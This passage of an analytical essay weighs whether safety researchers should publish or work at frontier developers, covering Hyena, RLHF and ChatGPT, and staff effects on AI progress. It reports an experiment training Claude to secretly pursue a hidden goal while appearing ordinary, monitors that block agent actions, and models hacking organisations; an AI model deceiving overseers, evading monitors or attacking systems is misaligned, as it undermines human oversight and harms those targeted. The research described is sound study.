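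Bensinger and Soares concede that more capable systems would help with some alignment experiments. But they think alignment is short of research in which each step depends on the one before, as opposed to research that many people can do in parallel. Nine research groups can run nine experiments at once, but they can't do nine consecutive steps in the time it takes to do one. If they are right, better models or more staff can't easily make up for a lost month. The month matters less if alignment mostly requires running many experiments on capable models.

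### Weighing the benefit to safety

Many papers advance both safety and capabilities, so their authors need a way to compare the two effects. In one simple model, s is all the safety work in the world, c is all the capabilities work, and things go well if the ratio s/c is high enough when dangerous AI arrives. A paper then does good if its own ratio is higher than the world's. Suppose 3 units of work out of 100 go to safety, so that s/c is 3/97, or about 0.031. A paper that adds one unit to both safety and capabilities raises the ratio to 4/98, or about 0.041. On this model, research that advances capabilities as much as safety is well worth publishing.

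The model strongly favors authors by assuming that enough safety work can make up for any amount of capabilities work. Capabilities researchers could build a dangerous system before anyone had finished a plan for controlling it, however many safety papers had appeared by then, so timing matters as well as the ratio. The model also doesn't account for quality. A safety paper on a problem that turns out not to matter still adds to c through its side effects, without adding to s.

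Conjecture thinks the author should have to make an overwhelming case, not merely a convincing one. Capabilities advances bring money, prestige and publications, so clever people will always find arguments for making them. One group can also go ahead without asking anyone else, so the most optimistic group decides for everyone.

Requiring an overwhelming case before publishing is reasonable for someone who intends to advance capabilities in the hope that safety will benefit. It is a poor standard for ordinary safety research, where researchers can be biased against publishing. A researcher who worries about side effects can easily overestimate how much her ideas would advance capabilities, particularly if she is new to the field and doesn't know what frontier developers have already tried. Under this standard she may publish nothing, and other safety researchers will lose work that almost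 no developer would have used.

### Interpretability and the Hyena architecture

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained model. It could let people check whether a model is deceiving them, but an engineer who understands a model can also see how to improve it. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares supports the research but wants researchers to keep private any findings that could significantly advance capabilities. He suggests a network of organisations that share results and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He thought at the time that the field was not close to such findings and that secrecy would hinder its growth. He also thought people worried about openness should deal with blatant capabilities research first.

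Responses to Soares described a drawback of secrecy that he may have underestimated. A small closed group could advance interpretability if progress depends on a few great insights, but secrecy would stop most of it if progress depends on software that thousands of people use, complain about and gradually improve.

Sceptics have asked for one example of interpretability research that led to a more capable model. The usual answer is Hyena, a design for language models. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention compares every word in a text with every other, so a text twice as long takes four times as many comparisons. Hyena replaces attention with operations whose computing requirements grow only slightly faster than the length of the text.

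Anthropic published the interpretability research in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head is a part of a transformer that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", the induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis reports that Redwood Research, another safety group, found the same mechanism in its own small models. When his team replaced an induction head's behaviour with a simple copying rule like this one, the rule recovered about 65% of the head's contribution to the model's predictions, and a slightly longer rule recovered another 10%.

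The connection to Hyena runs through an earlier design called H3, introduced in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022). The paper examined why state space models, which keep a running summary of a text instead of comparing all its words, were worse than transformers at language. It tested models on two small artificial tasks. One required a model to recall what had followed a special symbol, as an induction head does, and the other to look up the value that belonged to a given key. Transformers scored 100% on both. Two existing state space models scored 36% and 7% on the first task, and 86% and 78% on the second.

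Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models were bad at remembering particular words and at comparing words across a text, so they built H3 to do both. It scored 100% and 99.8% on two tests of these abilities. On ordinary English text, it came within 0.4 points of a transformer in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. Two older state space models were 3.4 and 4.3 points behind the transformer.

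Poli, Massaroli and colleagues then generalised H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023). They describe their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and cite the induction heads paper among others. In a summary also titled *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Hazy Research, the Stanford group behind both designs, confirms using such tasks to refine Hyena and choose between versions of it. So the claim that interpretability informed Hyena is true.

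Interpretability research supplied tests and a diagnosis, but most of the design of H3 and Hyena came from other research. H3 draws on state space models and on linear attention, a cheaper approximation of ordinary attention that requires less computation. Hyena includes H3 as a special case and adds ideas from signal processing and from fast methods for multiplying matrices. Fu and colleagues also cite a different paper for the lookup task. Researchers had tested models on toy problems long before anyone described induction heads, and someone would probably have soon noticed anyway that state space models were bad at copying.

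Poli and colleagues' tests may matter more than their model design. They found that models ranked in the same order on their artificial tasks as on a large collection of real text. Researchers who can rank designs using tiny models don't have to train a large model for each idea. Such tests could speed up research as a whole, and they become more valuable as training runs become more expensive.

Hyena matched a transformer's performance with 20% less computing power for training. If that saving had held at the frontier, it would have equaled about 74 days of algorithmic progress at a rate of threefold per year, and capabilities would have arrived about 30 days sooner. But Poli and colleagues showed the saving only in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and nearly all leading models still use transformers. Mamba, a later design in the same line, matched the training efficiency of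 modern transformers and needed much less computing power to run, though its fixed-size memory limits how much text it can copy exactly.

Yoshua Bengio and other researchers at Stanford and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, wrote *Hyena Hierarchy*. They could use what Anthropic's researchers had learned about induction heads without working at Anthropic, because the company had published it.

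## How employment at a developer changes risk when nothing is published

An engineer at Anthropic who shares her findings only with colleagues does not teach other developers anything while she works there. Any effect she has on risk comes from how Anthropic uses her work and reputation, and it depends heavily on her job. For example, training models may increase risk, while monitoring them may reduce it.

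### Building the next model

Most jobs at a frontier developer help it build more capable models. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, includes sales, fundraising and human resources jobs among these, as well as research, because they make the company more successful. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid such jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to want the company to succeed.

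The guide also ranks technical jobs by how likely they are to bring dangerous AI closer. Scaling up models ranks highest, and work after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and building applications, ranks lower. 80,000 Hours last revised the guide substantially in August 2024, and this ranking is now outdated. Anson Ho's estimate of algorithmic progress rises to about tenfold a year when it includes post-training, so an engineer who refines models after pre-training may now hasten dangerous AI as much as one who scales them up.

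Employees who publish nothing can still take their knowledge to another company. Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Anthropic could benefit from the skills he had built at OpenAI whether or not he had published a paper.

### Safety work that helps a company ship

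Safety staff can speed up a developer too, because customers want a model that does what they ask and doesn't embarrass them. The same applies to models the company uses itself. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action before the agent could carry it out. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 of the roughly one billion that month. A second system looked for suspicious behaviour afterwards and sent about 50 cases a week to human reviewers.

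The people who built these monitors made the agents safer. They may also have let Anthropic use more agents to build its next model, since a cautious company without monitors would have to run fewer agents or have people check more of their work. If Anthropic would have run all 30,000 agents anyway, the monitors reduced risk with almost no downside. If it would have run only 3,000 without them, the monitors also helped make its research workforce ten times larger.

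A careful developer waits until its safety staff are satisfied before it releases a model, so good safety work brings the next release forward. A careless developer releases its models and runs its agents whether or not anyone has made them safe, so a safety researcher there does little to speed it up. Some safety researchers think that ten thoughtful people could achieve a lot at a careless company, even with a small budget, and that one more person matters less at Anthropic, which already has many. This assumes that the careless company would let those ten people make changes.

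### Reputation

A developer with respected safety staff can hire other people more easily. Dario Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. In remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so.

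A safety researcher who never works on a training run could still speed up the development of dangerous capabilities if her presence persuades capabilities engineers to join. Coxon, for example, specialised in pre-training but joined Anthropic because he believed in its efforts to make models safe, according to Financial Express (2026). Publishing nothing weakens this effect, since papers are a common way to advertise a safety team, but applicants still hear who works at each developer.

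Amodei argues in defence that rivals copy good practices. 80,000 Hours cites Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying safeguards to its models' capabilities, which seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both created similar policies within a year. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that even its best practices are woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice only to fit in.

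Critics also worry that a company can cite its safety team when it lobbies against regulation, and that the team's members may have no say in this. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved to Anthropic from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to limit this problem in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He concedes that taking the job signals some endorsement. He also writes that the technology Anthropic is developing has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that he might push harder for regulation than Anthropic does. Few employees publish such detailed statements, though, and legislators are unlikely to read them.

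### Pay, shares and confidentiality

Employees who see a danger may have reasons to keep quiet about it. 80,000 Hours notes that frontier developers pay very well and often reward people for staying several years, so some stay longer than they think they should. Owning shares adds a conflict of interest. A researcher with $5 million of her employer's shares would lose $500,000 if she argued successfully for a delay that cut the company's value by 10%.

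Carlsmith accepted shares in Anthropic despite this conflict. He wants the money partly to donate and partly for his own security, and he intends to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. In the discussion of his post, another Anthropic employee reported almost never thinking about share prices when arguing for something that would cost the company money. A reader replied that this was weak evidence because people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed the risk was real but thought colleagues' opinions and a stable, prestigious job were much stronger sources of bias.

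Yoshua Bengio says that, as a university professor, he played down warnings about AI for years because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved. A researcher at Anthropic who refused shares would remove a financial bias, but she would still be biased by wanting to continue her work.

Confidentiality can silence people even after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company or mention that they had signed. It stopped after a public outcry. Carlsmith negotiated much looser terms with Anthropic. He needs approval to write about his work there, but can otherwise write what he likes about AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself.

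Staff have spoken up a lot in 2026. When Coxon resigned in September and said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. According to Financial Express, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development.

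So employment doesn't stop people from saying that their product might kill everyone. It may do more to stop them from acting on that belief when doing so requires a large personal sacrifice. Signing the letter was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the letter asked for a coordinated slowdown, which would not put the signatories' own employers at a disadvantage.

### What people can do only from inside

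The best argument for employing safety researchers at frontier developers is that some safety work can't be done anywhere else. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes an experiment Hubinger was working on in 2023. He wanted to train a version of Claude to pursue a secret goal, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, while appearing to pursue an ordinary one. His team would then test whether standard safety training removed the deception. An outsider could try this on a model with downloadable weights, but not on Claude.

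Outsiders may also be studying models that the developers have already surpassed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026, and Anthropic's staff were using such models to speed up their research. If one of them had a dangerous flaw, people outside the company would probably not have noticed. An outsider who invents a better monitor also has to persuade someone at the company to install it, whereas an employee can build it into the system her colleagues already use.

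Employees can sometimes influence what their company does. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* says that current OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's political activities, in public and in private, and obtained clarifications and commitments. But companies do not always keep such commitments. OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to the work of its "superalignment" team, but reportedly never gave the team access to it. In 2024 several senior members of the team resigned, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

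It is harder to tell whether safety staff persuaded Amodei to delay pre-training Anthropic's next model in November 2026 or he decided for his own reasons. He said the company wanted better alignment and security first. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were moving, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These moves show that a job title is a poor guide to what an employee will be doing a year later. 80,000 Hours warns that staff can also move from safety to capabilities work, and has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to apply for other roles.

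An employee may also learn of a danger before the public does. Benton fears that a developer could lose control of its systems, or that its models could start improving themselves explosively, without anyone outside the company knowing. It is less clear what an employee could do with such knowledge. Companies restrict their most sensitive information to senior staff, and a whistleblower can usually speak out only once before the company keeps her away from anything important. She may therefore wait for unmistakable evidence, which may come too late or never.

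Outside evaluators now know some of what a developer's employees know. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned this from people outside Anthropic. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

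Developers can also limit what evaluators publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". An employee can read the redacted passages but is also bound by confidentiality. She has an advantage over METR mainly if she can use the information to change a decision within the company.

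### Should safety researchers leave?

Bengio's October 2026 appeal is milder than its title. He says he doesn't judge those who stay, and he accepts that insiders have far more information and resources for doing good. But he objects that the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the companies' usual excuse that a worse company or China would otherwise build such AI first, because he thinks no company is ready to build it safely, and neither is the US or China. Bengio has a stake in this advice, since he wants people who leave to join organisations like his own LawZero.

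Other critics go further and tell engineers never to join a frontier developer. They expect that a safety researcher there, even if never forced to work on capabilities, would do safety work that makes further scaling possible, or is used to excuse it, without solving the problem of controlling AI that is smarter than people. They also think nobody entering the field now could steer such a company, because she would have to rise to a powerful position, keep her own views, and then push the company to act against its financial interests. They would rather see technically skilled people preparing government policy.

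80,000 Hours thinks that alignment research, information security and some policy jobs can reduce risk even at a company that increases risk overall, so it disagrees with a blanket rule against working at one. Carlsmith agrees. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but says he would consider working there even if it didn't, as long as his own work did good. He accepts that governments need ways to restrain AI development, but argues that a pause only gives people time, which somebody has to use to learn how to make AI safe. He also thinks a frontier developer is well placed to show convincing evidence of danger, which could help bring about a pause.

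Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic, although he says it has no plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. He considers the risk from present models low but fears what may happen when AI improves itself. Someone could reasonably treat the lack of a plan as the reason to stay and look for one. Bengio would reply that people have been looking for years while the companies sped up, and that extra time would help more than another researcher.

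Much of the disagreement is about whether a slowdown is achievable. If governments could agree on one soon, a talented researcher would probably do more good by helping them than by improving one company's safeguards. If they can't, the companies will build very powerful models anyway, and those models will be safer if people like Hubinger have worked on them. Events in September 2026 gave some support to each side. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace, but President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, according to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

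Carlsmith acknowledges that Anthropic has already attracted a large share of safety researchers. This can lead to groupthink and leaves other organisations short of staff, and he says he accepts that he is making the problem worse. A researcher who agrees with every argument for working inside a developer might still do more good at one other than Anthropic.

### Who would fill the post

Employees often say that if they quit, someone else would do the same work. Benton describes colleagues who feel trapped because they believe less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped.

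How much a new employee adds to a developer's progress depends on whom the company would hire instead. Suppose an engineer gets a job training models, and the runner-up would have done 90% as much. If the company has only one vacancy, her taking the job adds 10% of her output to the company's progress. If the company is so short of talent that it hires both, she adds all of her output.

80,000 Hours thinks the second case is closer to the truth. It argues that high salaries and fast hiring suggest a talent shortage, and that an offer is evidence that the applicant would do better than the next person on the list. It also says replaceability is too hard to model to deserve much weight. These arguments are sensible, but they are based on inference rather than data on whom companies hire after someone declines. The shortage is also probably less severe for safety teams, which have many more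 applicants than places.

If a safety researcher is easy to replace, so is her contribution to safety. She can claim that someone else would have done the harmful part of her job but not the good part only if the runner-up for the job would have done relatively less of the good part, which might be true. Suppose the job consists of making a model follow instructions, which helps sell it, and looking for hidden dangers, which doesn't. An equally capable runner-up who cares less about catastrophe might do 95% as much of the first task as she would and 50% as much of the second. By taking the job, she would then add 5% of her product work and half of her search for dangers.

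This is the best case for "better me than someone else", and it is fairly strong. It fails if her managers decide how she divides her time, because then her concern about catastrophe makes little difference. It also weakens if the job changes her attitudes. 80,000 Hours warns that people tend to adopt their colleagues' attitudes, and some people it interviewed advised against joining a frontier developer for this reason.

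The calculation should also include the job a researcher leaves unfilled elsewhere. When safety groups outside the companies were short of money, a researcher who joined a company freed a grant for someone else, which increased the total amount of safety research. This argument is weaker for well-funded groups such as LawZero, which Bengio says is short of time and people rather than money. A researcher who chooses Anthropic over LawZero may now leave a vacancy that LawZero can't fill with money alone.

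80,000 Hours also makes the moral argument that someone who believes her work is harmful has a strong reason not to do it, even if another person would. This argument concerns her responsibility rather than the amount of risk, which stays the same if her replacement does identical work.

### Coxon and Benton

Two departures from Anthropic in the late summer of 2026 show that the effect of a researcher leaving depends on the researcher. Coxon, who trained models, quit the AI industry altogether, so Anthropic had less labour for building its next model unless it found an equally good replacement. His earlier move from OpenAI to Anthropic did not reduce the industry's labour in this way, because he only moved from one frontier developer to another.

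When Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, Anthropic lost work that was reducing risk, along with whatever that work did to help it release products. METR gained someone who knows how a frontier developer works. Benton thinks politicians won't restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening inside them, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. Whether his move reduced risk depends on whether he can do more by examining Anthropic than he could by improving it. Former employees may also face doubts about their independence, especially if they still own shares.

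Coxon's resignation probably mattered more as a warning than as a loss of labour. Ghaffary reports that it drove a surge of anxiety about AI, and within days several chief executives were calling for caution. The chief executives also had other reasons to speak, since the employees' letter had appeared in July and the companies' models had been hacking real organisations.

People listened to him partly because he had helped to build the models. But someone who joined a developer planning to resign publicly later would spend years speeding up the company in order to give one warning, and the next resignation will be less surprising. People can also get an audience without having worked for a frontier developer, as Bengio did when he briefed the UN Security Council on the recent incidents.

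### How much one person's labour matters now

The size of one employee's effect can be estimated roughly. Suppose 1,000 equally productive people do capabilities research at the leading developer, and dangerous capabilities are two years away. One more person increases the workforce by 0.1%. An estimate from the forum debates about publication implies that 10% more researchers would speed up progress by about 3%. On that basis, one more person would speed it up by about 0.03%, and dangerous capabilities would arrive about 0.22 days sooner.

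| The person who takes the job | How much sooner dangerous capabilities arrive |
|---|---|
| Average; the post would otherwise stay empty | 5 hours |
| Average; the runner-up would have done 90% as much | 32 minutes |
| Ten times as productive as average; the post would otherwise stay empty | 2.2 days |

The workforce of 1,000 is invented, and each person would matter more in a smaller one. Still, the table shows that whether a developer hires an ordinary engineer or an exceptional one matters much more than most people who argue about employment recognise.

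AI is changing these figures. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint, the company used a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working with no human in the loop). "Leads" is level 4, where the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at level 5.

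The 26% doesn't mean that Anthropic could manage with 26% fewer people. Even if those tasks took no human time, and nothing else became faster, staff would finish their work only 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so AI has probably also sped up much of the work that people still lead. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

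Staff who use the company's best internal model told METR that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If labour had grown twelvefold while progress doubled, a 10% increase in labour would speed up progress by about 2.7%, close to the 3% assumed above. This check is rough because people are bad at judging their own productivity, not everyone uses the best model, and staff already had some help from AI before October 2025.

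If AI multiplies everyone's output equally, each of the 1,000 researchers still contributes a thousandth of the total. But faster progress brings dangerous capabilities closer. If they are one year away instead of two, one person has half as long to affect when they arrive and changes the date by about two and a half hours. If AI takes over tasks completely, the human share shrinks and one person's labour matters even less. People who choose what the agents work on are an exception, because with 30,000 agents and 1,000 researchers, a good idea can have 30 agents working on it the same day.

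Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Anthropic is delaying one large training run while its staff carry on with smaller-scale research, so the estimate is weak evidence of what would happen if they left. Moving people to other work could have a larger effect. If 100 of the 1,000 researchers in the example moved permanently from capabilities to safety, progress would slow by about 3%, or roughly 22 days over two years.

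Rules about how a company uses its own models could have a larger effect than either. Anthropic has agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland predicts that keeping this rule while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model built by Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is no longer than this because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

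An employee with even a small influence on such a rule could therefore more than offset the effect of her own work. If she brings dangerous capabilities forward by 0.22 days, she would cancel that by raising the chance of a lasting 14-day wait by 0.6 percentage points, since 0.6% of 37 days is 0.22 days. That seems achievable for Hubinger or another senior researcher, but it is a lot to expect of a new engineer on a pre-training team, who can't count it in her favour unless she intends to argue for the rule.

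## Two cases: training from human feedback and training for reasoning

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual example of safety research that sped up AI. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT five years later. With models trained to reason, the product came before the published method. OpenAI released one in September 2024 without explaining its training method, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek published its own method four months later.

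### How training from human feedback works

Some goals are easier to recognise than to define. For example, it is hard to write a formula that rewards a simulated robot for a good backflip, but a person can watch two attempts and choose the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for training AI systems on such choices and tests it on simulated robots and Atari games.

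The robot's control program tries out movements. People watch pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and choose the clip they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips people choose. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the control program so that its movements earn higher scores. These steps run at the same time, so people keep judging the robot's latest behaviour, which makes it harder for the program to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

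The reward model also predicts which clip a person will choose. If clip A has a total score of a and clip B a total score of b, then

P(A preferred) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

With scores of 3 and 2, the probability that a person chooses the higher-scored option is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as well as possible. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71%.

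The method needed little human labour, because people judged less than 1% of what the program did and the reward model scored the rest. The experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of people's time, and about an hour was enough to teach the program a backflip.

The idea was older. Christiano and colleagues cite research on learning from human ratings and rankings that goes back to at least 2011, and they took the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. Their main contribution was to make this approach work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks.

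### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Three of the paper's six authors worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who was at OpenAI, describes the work that followed in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). In mid-2017 he and a colleague tried the method on a language model, but the prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving then led a team at OpenAI that completed its first such project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for products. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

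OpenAI's alignment team then built InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. Contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers. Contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 requests to train the model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

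Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT model from human feedback took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-3.

It is debatable whether this was a gain in capability, because RLHF mainly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. InstructGPT was much better than GPT-3 at following instructions, and it made things up about half as often on tasks that required it to stick to a supplied text. But it scored worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation until the team changed the training, which recovered most of the loss.

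OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it used the same methods as for InstructGPT but collected the data slightly differently. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. The underlying model had finished training in early 2022.

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that the company had shelved the chatbot that autumn and revived it only in November, after the alternatives failed to interest staff. A million people signed up within five days of its release. By January ChatGPT had about 100 million users, according to estimates in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023), and OpenAI had a $10 billion deal with Microsoft.

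### The dispute over ChatGPT's effect

Christiano published his defence of RLHF in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He argues that safety researchers need to build simple methods before they can work on harder ones. For example, some researchers hope to supervise very capable AI systems by having them debate in front of a human judge. This also requires training a model on expensive human judgments. Until someone builds the simple version, claims about how it will fail remain speculative.

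Critics worry that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a model to avoid behavior that looks bad to a rater but leaves bad behavior that looks fine. Christiano replies that researchers can still study models trained without it, and that companies would otherwise have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes. He also thought RLHF was not yet important to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

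Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed this last point in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano called this figure unreasonable until Habryka explained that he estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, much of it spending inside companies like Google. Ten billion is 2% to 5% of that, and Christiano said he could probably accept such an increase. They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of it.

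| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | Probably accepts $10 billion, if the total is $200–500 billion | About $10 billion |
| Effect of that money | 1–2 weeks, or less than a week if the increase lasts one year | 3–5 times the effect of average AI investment |
| Total effect of releasing ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka used the multiplier because he expected much of the new money to go directly into building human-level AI, whereas most AI investment pays for applications. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks, which explains only part of the disagreement. Habryka's total was higher partly because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. He also worried that Google and Microsoft seemed less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, which a count of weeks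 doesn't capture.

All these figures are guesses. Another reader calculated that an investment of $50 billion by each of four large companies would pay for about 55,000 people per company to work on AI. That seemed too many for companies with 100,000 to 200,000 staff in total, so the reader guessed about $50 billion for the major companies combined. With a smaller total, $10 billion would be a larger share and imply a larger acceleration. But Habryka had defended the $10 billion as a plausible fraction of how much AI investment varies with product success, so a smaller total would also shrink the $10 billion. The effect would be larger if ChatGPT permanently raised the growth rate of investment, as in Conjecture's argument about compounding.

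Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether OpenAI could have been as successful without RLHF. Christiano thought training models to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. InstructGPT provides some evidence against this, since contractors preferred its answers to those of a model trained only by imitation about 73% of the time. But a preference rate doesn't measure how much better the answers were. If one model were always very slightly better, raters who noticed would choose it 100% of the time.

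Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing Chat, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If they were right, RLHF might be what made a chatbot fit to sell. Others blamed poor training data, because Bing Chat often repeated itself and some earlier models without RLHF did not.

### The paper, the staff and the launch

Even if ChatGPT brought dangerous capabilities forward by several weeks, publishing the 2017 paper may have contributed little to that. If OpenAI's staff had done the same work on RLHF but published none of it, OpenAI would still have had the method and the language model, so it could have launched ChatGPT at about the same time.

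Without OpenAI's papers, rivals would have found it harder to respond to ChatGPT, some much more than others. Meta could draw on the papers when it used RLHF to train Llama 2, which it released in July 2023. Anthropic needed them less, because two of the 2017 authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, were among its founders. DeepMind had employed three of the other authors, and Irving was among the researchers on Sparrow, the chatbot trained from human feedback that DeepMind described in September 2022. RLHF had therefore spread to the leading developers before ChatGPT, partly through people who changed jobs.

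Habryka thought RLHF was not inevitable, because the only capabilities laboratories that had adopted it were OpenAI and Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Sparrow is only a partial counterexample, because Irving worked on it. Christiano replied that OpenAI would have done RLHF without him. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel credits OpenAI co-founder John Schulman with leading the creation of ChatGPT and with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train it. Christiano thinks Schulman would have built this or something equally good anyway, because he specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Both arguments are about what OpenAI's staff would have done, and neither depends on whether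 they published.

The launch itself had a large effect. Schulman says in Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard tests hardly differed from those of earlier models, but that people found it easier to access and use. His colleague Liam Fedus adds that the conversational training data helped a lot. Outside developers had been able to pay for access to the same basic models for almost a year, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he had expected one of them to build such a chatbot. OpenAI was partly responsible for the delay because it had long forbidden most of the interesting uses of chatbots.

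Christiano thinks people would soon have noticed what language models could do even without ChatGPT's launch, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months later. If he is right, the launch brought the rush of investment forward by only a few months.

Christiano guesses that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by even less, a few tenths of a percent. At 0.3%, four years of work would have brought powerful AI forward by about four days. This estimate includes everything he did for OpenAI, so the effect of his papers alone must be smaller, unless some of his other work slowed progress. He has an obvious interest in a low estimate, but even an effect ten times as large would be about six weeks.

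He thinks the better argument against safety researchers at OpenAI is that they helped train large language models. Amodei has confirmed that a safety team he started there did the early work on scaling up models, partly because the team thought forecasts of AI progress would help people take safety seriously. This work would have helped OpenAI even if the team had kept it private. Because the team published its results, rivals also learned that larger models were worth paying for.

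Christiano concedes a mistake that weakens his case for starting early. Debate and similar methods turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent those years on problems they could study with small models.

### How DeepSeek trained a model to reason

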